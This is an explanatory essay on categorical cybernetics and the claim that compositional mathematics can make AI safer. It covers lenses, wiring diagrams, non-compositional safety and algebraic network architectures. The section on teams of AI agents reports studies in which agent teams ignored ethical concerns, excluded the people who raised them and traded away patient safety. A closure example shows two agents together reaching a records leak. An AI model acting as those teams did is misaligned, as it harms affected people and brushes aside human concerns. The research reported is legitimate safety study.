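# How the compositional mathematics of learning is supposed to make AI safer

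## The mathematics, the safety claims and how to test them

Categorical cybernetics is a branch of applied mathematics that describes systems which learn, act and receive feedback. It treats each system as a part that can be connected to others to form larger systems. It uses category theory, the general study of how mathematical processes combine. According to the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022), the name dates from a 2019 blog post. The institute's founders define the older word, cybernetics, as "the control theory of complex systems", and concede that the original movement claimed too much in the 1960s and 1970s and then fell apart.

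Since about 2021, some researchers in this area and some of their funders have argued that the mathematics could make artificial intelligence safer. Most of their proposals depend on two ideas, the category and the lens. Both can be understood with school algebra and a little calculus.

### Categories and composition

A category consists of objects, maps between them (called morphisms) and a rule for composing maps (Mahlum 2026, *Systems of Systems with CT*). Given a map from A to B and another from B to C, the rule supplies a composite map from A to C. Every object also has an identity map, and composing any map with an identity map leaves it unchanged. Composition is associative, meaning that a chain of three maps gives the same result whether the first two or the last two are combined first.

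The standard example has sets as objects and functions as maps. If one function doubles a number and another adds one, doubling first sends 3 to 7 and adding first sends 3 to 8, so the order matters. A neural network is a long composite of such maps, one for each layer. Composition is associative, meaning that the bracketing doesn't change the result, so an engineer can cut the network at any point and study everything before the cut as a single map.

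Category theorists call a description of a whole *compositional* if one can compute it from the parts and how they fit together. The function a network computes is compositional in this sense, but it is much harder to determine whether the network's safety is too.

### Lenses

An ordinary function runs in one direction. In learning and control something also comes back, such as an error, a reward or a new sensor reading. A lens is a pair of maps that covers both directions. In the notation of Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, the two maps are

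- get: A → B, which carries information forwards, and
- put: A × B′ → A′, which takes the original input together with a response to the output, and returns a response to the input.

The primes mark responses. Composing a lens from A to B with a lens from B to C means running the two forward maps in order, then the two backward maps in reverse order. This requires keeping the intermediate values, because the backward maps use them.

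For example, if we square 2 and then triple the result, the forward pass gives 4 and then 12. For a smooth function, the backward map multiplies the incoming response by the function's derivative at the stored input. If a response of 1 enters at the far end, the backward map for tripling turns it into 3, and the one for squaring multiplies that 3 by 2 × 2 to give 12, which is the derivative of 3x² at x = 2. The rule for composing lenses has reproduced the chain rule of calculus, and backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, is the same calculation over many parts. Cruttwell and colleagues need only a few algebraic properties of the derivative for this to work, so their account also covers learning in circuits made of true-or-false gates, which have no slopes in the usual sense.

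Much of the literature uses *optics*, a generalisation in which the forward pass can save some other record of its input for the backward pass. The difference hardly affects the safety arguments.

### A learner as a parametrised lens

To model a learner, a parametrised lens adds an input P for the quantity that learning changes, such as the weights of a network. Its forward map has the form P × A → B, and its backward map has the form P × A × B′ → P′ × A′. The backward map returns one response for the parameter and one for the input.

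The smallest useful example is a model with a single weight p that computes p·x. Suppose p = 2, x = 3, the target is 5, and the error is the squared loss ½(output − target)².

The forward pass gives 2 × 3 = 6, with a loss of 0.5. The backward pass starts from the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is 6 − 5 = 1. The model's backward map multiplies this slope by x to get the gradient for the weight, 3, and by p to get the gradient for the input, 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. On the same example, the model now outputs 5.1 and the loss drops to 0.005.

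In this tiny model, x is data, so the learner discards its gradient. Suppose instead that x came from an earlier layer with its own weight q = 1.5 and input z = 2. The earlier layer receives the gradient for x, which is 2, as its incoming response and multiplies it by z to get a gradient of 4 for q. Differentiating the full two-layer formula by hand also gives 4. In practice, compositionality here means that the earlier layer needs only one number from the later layer to calculate its gradient, and no information about how the later layer works inside.

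The update rule is also a lens. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) describes gradient descent as a lens whose forward map passes the weight along unchanged and whose backward map subtracts the scaled gradient. Cruttwell and colleagues instead apply the learning rate at the loss, where −0.1 enters as the response. The backward pass turns this into −0.3 at the weight, and the optimiser adds it. Both methods give a new weight of 1.7, because the backward pass is linear in the response. Optimisers with a memory, such as momentum and Adam, fit the same pattern if the lens also carries stored state.

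Cruttwell and colleagues implemented this as a Python library and used it to train a network that recognises handwritten digits about as accurately as an equivalent model in Keras, a mainstream deep learning framework. The experiment is good evidence that the notation is correct and can be implemented in working code, but it isn't evidence about safety, because the lens version of gradient descent computes the same updates as the usual one.

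### Machines and wiring diagrams

The same pair of maps can describe a system that does not learn. A Moore machine has a set of states S, an output map S → O that reads an output from the current state, and an update map S × I → S that takes the current state and an input to the next state. *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* (2024) uses the Moore machine as the simplest example of a system with an interface, meaning the inputs it accepts and the outputs it shows to other systems. The output map runs forwards and the update map runs backwards, so a Moore machine is a lens from (S, S) to (O, I). The textbook *Polynomial Functors* (2023) also treats it as a single lens of this form.

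In an example with a room and a thermostat, the room's state is its temperature, which is also its output. The temperature rises one degree per step if the heater signal is on and falls one degree if it is off. The thermostat's state is the heater signal, on or off. Its next state is on if the incoming temperature is below 20, and off otherwise.

A wiring diagram joins the room and the thermostat by specifying which outputs feed which inputs. It is also a lens. Its forward map selects the output visible from outside, here the temperature. Its backward map gives each machine its next input, which is the heater signal for the room and the temperature for the thermostat. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) build joined systems this way, placing the machines side by side and composing the result with the wiring lens. They single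 out three basic wirings: parallel, in which the machines do not interact; cascade, in which one machine feeds the next; and feedback, in which an output returns as an input.

Starting at 19 degrees with the heater on, the joined system passes through 20 (on), 21 (off), 20 (off), 19 (off) and 18 (on), and returns to 19 (on), so it swings between 18 and 21 forever. Neither machine's definition contains the numbers 18 or 21, but both follow from the two machines and the wiring.

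| System | Forward map | Backward map |
|---|---|---|
| One-weight model | weight p, input x ↦ p·x | p, x, response r ↦ r·x for the weight, r·p for the input |
| Gradient descent | weight ↦ weight | weight, gradient ↦ weight − 0.1 × gradient |
| Room | temperature ↦ temperature | temperature, heater signal ↦ next temperature |
| Thermostat | heater signal ↦ heater signal | heater signal, temperature ↦ next heater signal |
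| Wiring | temperature, heater signal ↦ temperature | temperature, heater signal ↦ heater signal to the room, temperature to the thermostat |

The gradient descent row has the form of a Moore machine. The weight is both its state and its output, and the gradient is its input. In the worked example, the state was 2, the input was 3 and the next state was 1.7; a second pass over the same data gives 1.67. The same notation can therefore describe the training of a controller and the plant that the controller runs, and in principle a single diagram can contain both.

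It also applies to many kinds of system. Capucci and Myers let the update return a set of possible next states, a probability distribution over them, or a rate of change, which covers uncertain systems and differential equations. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, extend parametrised optics to the main families of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and take the fit as strong evidence that the approach is natural. That seems a fair judgement of the notation. But the algorithms behave as they did before, so the notation would have to provide more than a common way of writing them down to make AI safer.

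### Where the safety claim came from

In 2021, Capucci and colleagues sought a common framework for processes that interact with an environment on one side and a controller on the other. They worked out examples from neural networks, where the controller is an optimiser, and from games, where it is a group of players. They made no claim about AI safety, but they touched on an idea that safety researchers care about when they remarked that agency belongs to the model of a system rather than to the system itself.

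The link with safety came from *Finding the Right Abstractions*, an online meeting held over six days in May 2021. It grew out of exchanges between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the mathematical foundations of safe superhuman AI, and the Topos Institute, a centre for category theory. David Spivak, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant organised it, and the Long Term Future Fund of the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for it. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* bases the case for the meeting on two premises. The first is that AI safety depends on notions such as agency, intelligence and control, for which nobody has a good mathematical account. The second is that category theory has clarified other complicated structures that numbers describe badly. Together these are a reason to try category theory on the safety notions, though they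 do not establish that it will succeed.

Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist who served as the meeting's recorder, reported that in many of the conversations he overheard, a safety researcher would pose a problem and someone, often a category theorist, would question the concept behind it. When one safety researcher spoke of controlling AI, someone asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathized with the category theorists, but in most of these exchanges he did not hear them go on to offer tools. Some of the lectures came closer to doing so. Garrabrant, for example, presented a method for using statistical data to prove that certain causal relationships exist, without assuming in advance how the world divides into variables. Hirsh proposed a follow-up meeting on testing the right abstractions.

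These contacts continued after the summit. The organisers had given participants a recorded conversation with David Dalrymple as preparation. By February 2025 Dalrymple was running Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) lists two of the summit's lecturers, David Jaz Myers and Sophie Libkind, among the people the programme funds.

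Three routes from the mathematics to safety are now in play:

- *Architectures.* Designers give a neural network an algebraic structure that fixes some feature of its behaviour whatever it learns; the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, the CyberCat Institute under its full name, writes of networks with "invariant preferences" about states of the world.
- *World models for verification.* Modellers assemble a mathematical description of an AI system's environment from parts, so that people can check the system's actions against it before relying on them.
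- *Definitions of agency.* Theorists look for an exact account of what makes something an agent, in the hope that safety researchers can then reason about agents and their goals without guesswork.

These are separate projects, and practitioners treat them that way. In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, the pseudonymous Moby-Dick (2026) asked an online forum of category theorists who was working on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right aims. John Baez pointed to Safeguarded AI but added that it was not exactly about alignment. He wrote that its purpose is to let people tell an AI system exactly what they want and check that it does exactly that. Another member, Jonty Male, described the search for definitions of agents as a different, longer-term line of work.

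### Four questions for a theory of change

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to produce a result. The term comes from programme evaluation. The Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* asks for each step and the mechanisms and assumptions behind it, so that evaluators can compare every part of the chain with what happened. AI safety researchers now use the term too, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives a theory of change for research agendas. Its theory for capability testing is that laboratories and regulators will learn when models acquire dangerous abilities and can then judge what security is needed.

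In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), Baez gives a very short version of the argument for category theory, saying that software built on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. In full, the argument is that mathematicians prove a result, engineers build something that meets its conditions, a developer uses it, and that use prevents some harm. Any of these steps can fail, and four questions help to find the one that does.

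*Is the formal result about the deployed system?* In a room that gains or loses exactly one degree per step, the temperature is certain to swing between 18 and 21 degrees. A real room has windows, so its temperature changes less regularly. A proof about the model applies to the real room only as far as the model resembles it, and the same limit applies to a proof about a network that engineers later retrain or connect to new software. Nora Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, writes in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that a regulator or customer who receives a proof from someone else also needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

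Even when a result is true of the right system, we still need to ask *whether it concerns the harm that matters*. A bound on the room's temperature does not protect against a heater that leaks carbon monoxide. The training step above reduced the loss from 0.5 to 0.005, which is a benefit only if the loss measures something worth reducing. Baez's description of Safeguarded AI leaves the same gap, because a system can do exactly what its user asked even when the request was careless or malicious.

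*Does category theory add something that rival methods lack?* Category theorists disagree about this. In October 2025 a master's student, Pierre R (2025), in *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*, passed on a professor's question to the same forum, asking whether any important result about AI depends on category theory or whether the theory only restates things more briefly. Ryan Wisnesky replied that category theory applies to any compositional system as group theory applies to any symmetric one, but that clever people can often do without it. James Deikun thought that there were probably no such important results yet, but he did not count that heavily against category theory, since hardly any theory applies to the AI that people use in practice. Baez thought the value lay mainly in software environments, with theorems often serving to show that the software makes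 sense. If he is right, software based on category theory should be compared with other software for modelling and verification, and an elegant restatement of backpropagation does not settle that comparison. The comparison is demanding. For instance, assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part is guaranteed to behave in a certain way provided its surroundings meet a condition, was in use for Moore machines before Capucci and Myers gave it a categorical form.

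The remaining practical question is whether the approach can work at the needed size and in time. The demonstration by Cruttwell and colleagues classified small images of digits. Capucci and Myers cover only the abstract algebra and leave practical implementations to future work. Ammann measures progress by the kinds of system researchers can model and by how close the verified products are to real use, from toy examples up to whole systems that survive change and attack. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann says frontier AI has already advanced faster than the programme's planners expected in early 2024.

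## Why joining safe parts need not give a safe whole

Researchers use the word *compositional* for three different properties. Descriptions are compositional if joining two systems according to a wiring diagram always produces another system of the same kind. Behaviour is compositional if one can work out what the whole does from what the parts do. A guarantee is compositional if it holds for the whole whenever it holds for every part.

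Lenses and wiring diagrams let us combine descriptions of parts into a description of the whole. A safety argument usually also needs guarantees that still hold after the parts are joined, and the notation does not provide these. For example, a thermostat made for an air conditioner switches on when the room reaches 20 degrees. If an engineer wires it to a heater instead, the combined system is mathematically well defined, but from 20 degrees upwards it heats the room without limit, even though both parts work as designed.

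### Computing the behaviour of the whole

*The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* (Spivak, 2015) gives an exact definition of compositional behaviour. A procedure that extracts some feature from a system is compositional if joining the systems and then extracting the feature gives the same result as extracting it from each part and then combining the results.

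Spivak proves that steady states pass this test. A steady state is one that a machine stays in while its input does not change. Counting a machine's steady states for each pair of an input and an output gives a matrix. Joining machines in series corresponds to multiplying their matrices, and feedback corresponds to adding up diagonal entries.

In the earlier example, the room warms or cools by one degree at every step, so it has no steady states and its matrix contains only zeros. The thermostat has one steady state for each temperature, which is "on" below 20 degrees and "off" otherwise. To count the steady states of the joined system, we multiply the two machines' entries for each combination of temperature and heater signal, then add the results. Every product is zero, so the total is too, which agrees with the endless swing between 18 and 21 degrees. If the heater were too weak to warm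 the room above 19 degrees, the room would have one steady state, at 19 degrees with the heater on. The total would then be 1, and the joined system could stay at 19 degrees with the heater running forever. We can find this out without simulating the joined system, which avoids more work in larger systems because each added machine multiplies the number of joint states.

A whole can lack a property that all its parts have, even when we can compute whether the whole has it from whether each part does. For example, we can tell whether a sum is odd from whether each of the two numbers is odd, but two odd numbers add up to an even one.

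Some features also fail Spivak's test. Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, give an example with three points, which we can read as an infected person, a vulnerable person and a third person. One local authority knows of contact between the infected person and the third person. Another knows of contact between the third person and the vulnerable one. Each authority correctly reports that its own records show no route for the infection to reach the vulnerable person, but the merged records contain one. No rule for combining the two reports could have revealed this route, because two authorities with no contacts on record would have given the same reports, and their merged records would contain no route.

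Adam and Dahleh (2019) call this a generative effect in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*. An observation leaves out details of each system, and those details interact when the systems are joined. Adam and Dahleh stress that the effect comes from the choice of observation rather than from the systems. If the authorities pass on their full contact records, the effect disappears. Whether safety is compositional therefore depends on what information about each part is available.

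### Joint systems that do not split

Two machines side by side always form a joint machine. Capucci and Myers need this to hold for uncertain systems too. If each machine can move to any state in some set, the joint machine can move to any pair with one state from each set. If each machine has a probability distribution over its next states, the probability of a pair is the product of the two machines' probabilities, which assumes that the machines move independently.

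Rebuilding a whole from its parts can fail. Suppose two coins are each fair but always land the same way up. If we rebuild the pair from the two separate coins, each of the four outcomes gets a probability of one quarter, including the two that never occur.

Safety requirements can have this form too. An airlock is safe if at least one of its two doors is closed, which allows three of the four combinations of open and closed. No pair of separate conditions, one for each door, allows exactly those three. If the conditions let each door open, they also let both open together, and separate conditions can prevent this only by keeping one door permanently shut. Engineers instead use an interlock, which is part of the connection between the doors.

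Explanations of a system's parts can also fail to combine. Wang (2026), in *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, covers a four-state machine with two overlapping patches and gives a simple explanation of the outputs in each. The explanations agree on the overlap, but no single explanation fits the whole machine. One state from each patch leads into the same shared state, and that shared state would have to continue with different outputs for each.

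### Two harmless capabilities and a forbidden one

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. Its model consists of capabilities, such as searching for flights or querying a database, and rules that each add new capabilities once all the required ones are present. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything an agent can reach from it by applying rules until nothing new appears. In the paper's example, a travel-booking system starts with two capabilities, reading a request and looking up the customer's profile, and reaches all twelve capabilities in five rounds. One of them, offering a discounted package, becomes available only once the system can book the flight, book the hotel and arrange insurance.

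A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The smallest counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where only f is forbidden. A single rule produces f from u₁ and u₂ together. An agent that holds only u₁ cannot apply the rule, so its closure is just {u₁}, which is safe. An agent that holds only u₂ is safe for the same reason. Together, the two agents hold both capabilities and can reach f. For instance, u₁ might be access to medical records, u₂ the ability to send messages outside the hospital, and f the ability to leak a patient's records.

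Spera presents this as the first formal proof, to the author's knowledge, that safety is non-compositional when capabilities combine in this way. But Spera concedes, in discussing earlier work, that the observation is not new mathematics. Logicians knew it from systems of if-then rules, computer scientists from Petri nets (a standard model of concurrent processes), and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine harmless permissions. Spera claims only the formulation for AI agents as new.

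Spera also argues that the failure cannot occur when every rule has a single ingredient, which is right as long as the rules stay fixed. Anything the team reaches then traces back to one starting capability, and the agent that held it could have got there alone. But merging rules can also cause the failure. In the contagion example, every link joins only two people, and the failure still occurs because the authorities merge their links. Agents that bring their own tools or permissions into a team merge rules in the same way.

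Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong. One is that gaining capabilities has diminishing returns, but in the three-capability example, adding u₂ to nothing gains one capability, while adding it to u₁ gains two. The other is that it is computationally hard (coNP-complete) to decide whether a given unsafe set becomes safe as soon as it loses any one member. Spera's own fast algorithm for computing closures can decide this with one run on the full set and one with each member removed. Neither error affects the counterexample. The same algorithm can also soundly check whether a team is safe, by computing the closure of its members' pooled capabilities. This requires knowing those capabilities and the rules, not just that each member passed a safety check.

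Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, for evidence that such combinations are common. Of these, 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%) contained at least one conjunctive dependency, meaning a step that needs several earlier results at once. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two annotators who labelled a sample by hand agreed well with each other. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more datasets, but those results were pending when the paper appeared.

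These figures suggest that conjunctive dependencies are frequent, but they do not measure danger. Booking a flight that requires both a price and a visa check counts as one, and it is harmless. Spera acknowledges that the data do not show any safety incidents.

The author also has a commercial interest in the subject. NVIDIA's *Startup Uses Speech AI to Coach Contact-Center Agents Into Boosting Customer Satisfaction* names Cosimo Spera as founder and chief executive of Minerva CQ, which provides AI for call centres. The paper lists a provisional patent on its methods, and a companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), applies them to "revenue-aware" customer service and includes revenue projections. This interest doesn't matter for the proof, which anyone can check in a minute, but it is a reason to wait for independent replication of the data.

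### A machine that is safe until it has neighbours

A system's neighbours can also make it unsafe, even when no rule needs two ingredients. *How to stay locally safe in a global world* (Master, 2023) begins with the owner of a single state machine, who regards a set P of its states as safe and starts the machine somewhere in a smaller set I inside P. The owner wants to know whether the machine can ever leave P.

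Master answers this with a next-step operator, written ■. For any set A of states, ■(A) is the set of all states that the machine can reach from A in one step, whatever input arrives. We start with I, add everything reachable in one step, and repeat until the set stops growing. The result is the least fixed point, which is the smallest set X that satisfies

X = ■(X) ∪ I.

It contains exactly the states that the machine can ever reach, so the machine is safe if X lies inside P.

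Suppose a pump can be idle, running or burst, and on its own it only switches between idle and running. Starting from {idle}, the calculation gives {idle, running} and then stops, so the pump is safe. We then connect it to a valve. A running pump can make the valve shut, and a shut valve can make the pump burst. The calculation now continues from {idle, running} to include "valve shut" and then "pump burst", even though the pump's own rule has not changed.

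In the full version on the CyberCat Institute's website, Jade Master models such a network as a *world*, a graph with a set of states at each vertex and an update rule on each edge. The *total machine* combines all the rules. Master calls the starting set I "locally safe in a global context" if the least fixed point for the total machine stays inside P. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because the pump would count as unsafe if it affected the valve at all. In a more sensible version, only the reachable states that belong to the pump must stay inside P.

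The total machine may be too large to analyse directly, so Master proposes to follow sets of states along the paths of the graph. The pump is then safe if every path from the pump back to itself carries I into P. Master described the proof as half-completed. The result holds with the more sensible version of the definition, since every reachable state of the pump lies at the end of some such path. But a graph with loops has infinitely many paths, so in practice one still has to compute a fixed point.

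The total machine in Master's model records the state of only one vertex at a time, so ten machines with ten states each give 100 states, whereas a full joint description would have ten billion. This keeps the model small, but none of its states represents two airlock doors being open at once. The model can therefore detect danger that passes from neighbour to neighbour, as in the pump example, but not danger that requires two conditions together, as in Spera's, unless the modeller first merges the machines concerned into one.

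### Teams of AI agents

Language models do not come with formal guarantees, and the good behaviour that developers train into a single agent may not carry over to a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than single agents did. The transcripts suggested that dividing the work was partly responsible. A manager agent split each task into subtasks, and constraints that it did not write into a subtask tended to disappear. In the consulting teams, agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then left the senders out of later messages.

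Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", but the effect varied across the models and tasks they tested. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the consulting tasks and a medical task but stayed the same on a news recommendation task. They found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models, though one scored low on ethics even when working alone and the other struggled to work in a team at all.

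A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), looked for the mechanism. In its main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. No program can meet both goals, and the researchers measured which one the agents sacrificed.

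Each team had a project manager and eight coders who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a news recommendation task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

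Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to have at least one agent test the finished program on real data, notice harm to patients, or try to fix that harm. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

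This is fairly good evidence, with some weaknesses. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The three behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task. All the agents ran on Claude models.

Peer review, safety-focused review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The document alone raised the score by about 15 points, but almost none of that gain came from more testing or fixing. The researchers infer that the document made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

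### Could an interface condition express this?

Compositional methods could partly address this problem. Suppose each coder's module comes with a guarantee that it does its own job and an assumption that somebody has tested the finished program on patient records. In the basic team, nobody guarantees that test. Anyone who compares the assumptions with the guarantees will find the gap before the team starts work. Appointing a safety lead adds the missing guarantee. Test logs and permission to edit files can also be observed at an interface.

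An instruction to a language model only makes some behaviour more likely, whereas a mathematical guarantee always holds. Srinivasan and colleagues also told each of the eight coders that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In theory, any one of these instructions would supply the missing guarantee, but together they did not reliably close the gap. It is also hard to write a condition against explaining harm away, because an agent that does so sends an ordinary-looking message. Someone would first have to define rationalisation in terms of the agent's outputs. A formal check would still have been useful, because it would have shown at the outset that the two goals conflict, so that a person could decide which one to relax.

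Defenders of compositional safety proofs can accept all of these examples, because the proofs add conditions on how parts are joined and do not assume that a whole inherits the safety of its parts. In the framework of Capucci and Myers, whoever connects certified machines must also certify the wiring diagram. They must show that the parts' guarantees and the outside conditions together satisfy every part's assumptions and imply the guarantee for the whole. The heater with the air conditioner's thermostat fails this check because the room stays within its limits only if the heater turns off when the room is warm, and this thermostat turns it on. Spera's two agents also fail, since "this agent holds only u₁" and "that agent holds only u₂" do not imply that the pair cannot reach f.

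## Neural network architectures derived from algebraic structure

Developers usually train a neural network and then look for guarantees about it. In the algebraic approach, a designer instead starts by choosing a property, works out which networks have it whatever their weights are, and trains only those.

*Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious version of this idea. Two of its six authors worked at a start-up called Symbolica and the other four at Google DeepMind. They start from the two ways in which researchers describe networks. Some state a constraint, for example that shifting an image should shift the result by the same amount. Others list the array operations that a computer has to perform. Software packages such as PyTorch handle these operations well, but it is hard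 to tell from a long list of them which constraints the network satisfies. Gavranović and colleagues want one algebra that covers both the constraints and the operations.

### Two inputs and a swap

A network is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way. The smallest useful case has two inputs, say the brightness of two pixels, and one transformation, which swaps them. A linear layer with four weights computes

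y₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂
y₂ = c·x₁ + d·x₂

If we swap the inputs, the layer gives a·x₂ + b·x₁ and c·x₂ + d·x₁. If we swap the original outputs instead, we get c·x₁ + d·x₂ and a·x₁ + b·x₂. The two results agree for every input only if d = a and c = b. The weight matrix must therefore have the form [[a, b], [b, a]], which reduces the number of free weights from four to two.

With a = 2 and b = 1, the inputs (3, 5) give (11, 13), and the inputs (5, 3) give (13, 11). Training can change a and b, but the program stores only one copy of each, so no training data can break the symmetry.

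The same calculation works for a ring of k pixels that we can rotate by any number of places. It reduces k² weights to k, so 100 pixels need 100 weights instead of 10,000. The resulting layer is a convolution, which image-recognition networks have used since the 1980s.

Composing equivariant layers also preserves equivariance, unlike many of the safety properties discussed above. If swapping a layer's inputs swaps its outputs, and the same is true of the next layer, then it is true of the two layers together. Applying the same nonlinear function to each output also preserves this property, but a single unconstrained layer can break it.

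A layer is *invariant* if swapping its inputs leaves its outputs unchanged. This requires a = b and c = d, so the outputs are a·(x₁ + x₂) and c·(x₁ + x₂). The two outputs can differ, since a need not equal c, but Gavranović and colleagues mistakenly write that they must be equal.

### Monads and their algebras

Gavranović and colleagues use monads to fit this example into a general theory. A *monad* is, roughly, a systematic way to write expressions without evaluating them. For every set X, it gives a set M(X) of expressions about the elements of X, and any function on elements can also act on the elements inside an expression. A monad also has one operation that turns an element into a trivial expression and another that flattens an expression made of expressions into a single expression. Turning an expression, or each element inside it, into a trivial expression and then flattening the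 result must give back the original expression. If expressions are nested three deep, the order of flattening must not matter.

A *group* is a collection of reversible transformations that includes "do nothing" and any combination of its members. Every group gives a monad whose expressions are pairs (g, x), each standing for the instruction "apply g to x" before it is carried out. The trivial expression for x is ("do nothing", x). Flattening turns (g, (h, x)) into (gh, x), where gh means h followed by g.

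An *algebra* for a monad is a set together with a rule for evaluating the expressions. The rule must evaluate a trivial expression to the element it contains. It must also give the same answer whether we evaluate a nested expression from the inside out or flatten it first. For example, evaluating "swap the result of swapping (3, 5)" from the inside out gives (5, 3) and then (3, 5). Flattening it first turns the two swaps into "do nothing", which also gives (3, 5). For a group, these two conditions are the textbook definition of a group action, so a group action is an algebra for this monad.

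A map between two algebras is a function f that respects evaluation. Evaluating an expression and then applying f must give the same result as applying f inside the expression and then evaluating. For a group this means

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

which is the definition of equivariance. The matrices [[a, b], [b, a]] are exactly the linear maps from the two-pixel algebra to itself.

So far this only renames what specialists in *geometric deep learning*, the study of networks with symmetries, already knew. The new theory's value depends on what it adds for structures that do not come from groups. These structures matter because many computations, unlike group transformations, cannot be reversed. A route-finding program, for example, discards every route except the best one.

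### From lists to recurrent networks

A list is either empty or an item followed by another list. To turn lists into values of some other kind, we need a value r₀ for the empty list and a rule r₁ that combines an item with the result for the rest. Gavranović and colleagues treat r₀ and r₁ as an algebra too, in a looser sense that imposes no equations. Lists form an algebra of the same kind, in which r₀ is the empty list and r₁ attaches an item to the front. A map f from lists to another such algebra must satisfy

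f(empty) = r₀
f(item, rest) = r₁(item, f(rest))

Exactly one function satisfies these equations for each choice of r₀ and r₁. If r₀ is 0 and r₁ is addition, the function sums the list. Programmers call such a function a fold. The second equation serves the same purpose as equivariance, because it fixes in advance how the output changes when the input gains an item.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, called its hidden state. The fold becomes a recurrent network when r₁ is given adjustable weights. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and each step computes item + p × state, where p is the adjustable weight. For the list 2, 3, 4 and p = 0.5, the fold starts from the end of the list and computes 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, then 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, then 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. The two equations define the network for lists of any length.

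Other data structures give other networks:

| Structure | What the network must respect | Resulting network |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts of a grid | moving the input | convolutional layer |
| Lists | attaching an item | recurrent network that reduces a sequence to one result |
| Binary trees | joining two subtrees | recursive network, which works up from the leaves |
| Mealy machines | taking an input, giving an output and changing state | recurrent network with an output at every step |

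A Mealy machine is like a Moore machine, except that its output can depend on the current input. The last row also has a version for Moore machines, so a recurrent network is in effect a Moore or Mealy machine that learns.

### How the theory expresses weight sharing

The recurrent network above uses the same p at every step, but composition alone does not require this. Composing parametrised functions places their parameters side by side, so three steps give

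2 + p₁ × (3 + p₂ × (4 + p₃ × 0))

with three separate weights. To tie them, Gavranović and colleagues put a copying map in front of the network that sends p to (p, p, p). The two-pixel layer works the same way, with a map that sends (a, b) to (a, b, b, a). They do this in a setting called Para, which has parametrised functions as its maps and also has maps between those maps. The extra maps replace one set of weights with another.

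As a lens, copying a weight duplicates it in the forward pass and adds the gradients of the copies in the backward pass. At p = 0.5, the three separate weights have gradients of 5, 2 and 0, which add up to 7. Differentiating the tied formula, 2 + 3p + 4p², also gives 3 + 8p = 7.

Gavranović and colleagues prove that algebras of this kind can exist only if their weights come with maps for copying and discarding. Weight sharing therefore follows from the definitions and doesn't have to be added by hand. They only conjecture the more general result that, for a wide class of structures, single cells correspond exactly to fully unrolled networks.

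The theory explains networks that engineers had already invented, and the paper reports no training runs. Designers also still have to solve the constraints. That took one line of algebra for two pixels, and good software can do it for permutations and for movements in three-dimensional space, but for many other structures nobody knows how. Gavranović and colleagues hope for networks that can learn only correctly typed programs and, in time, for "verifiable AI".

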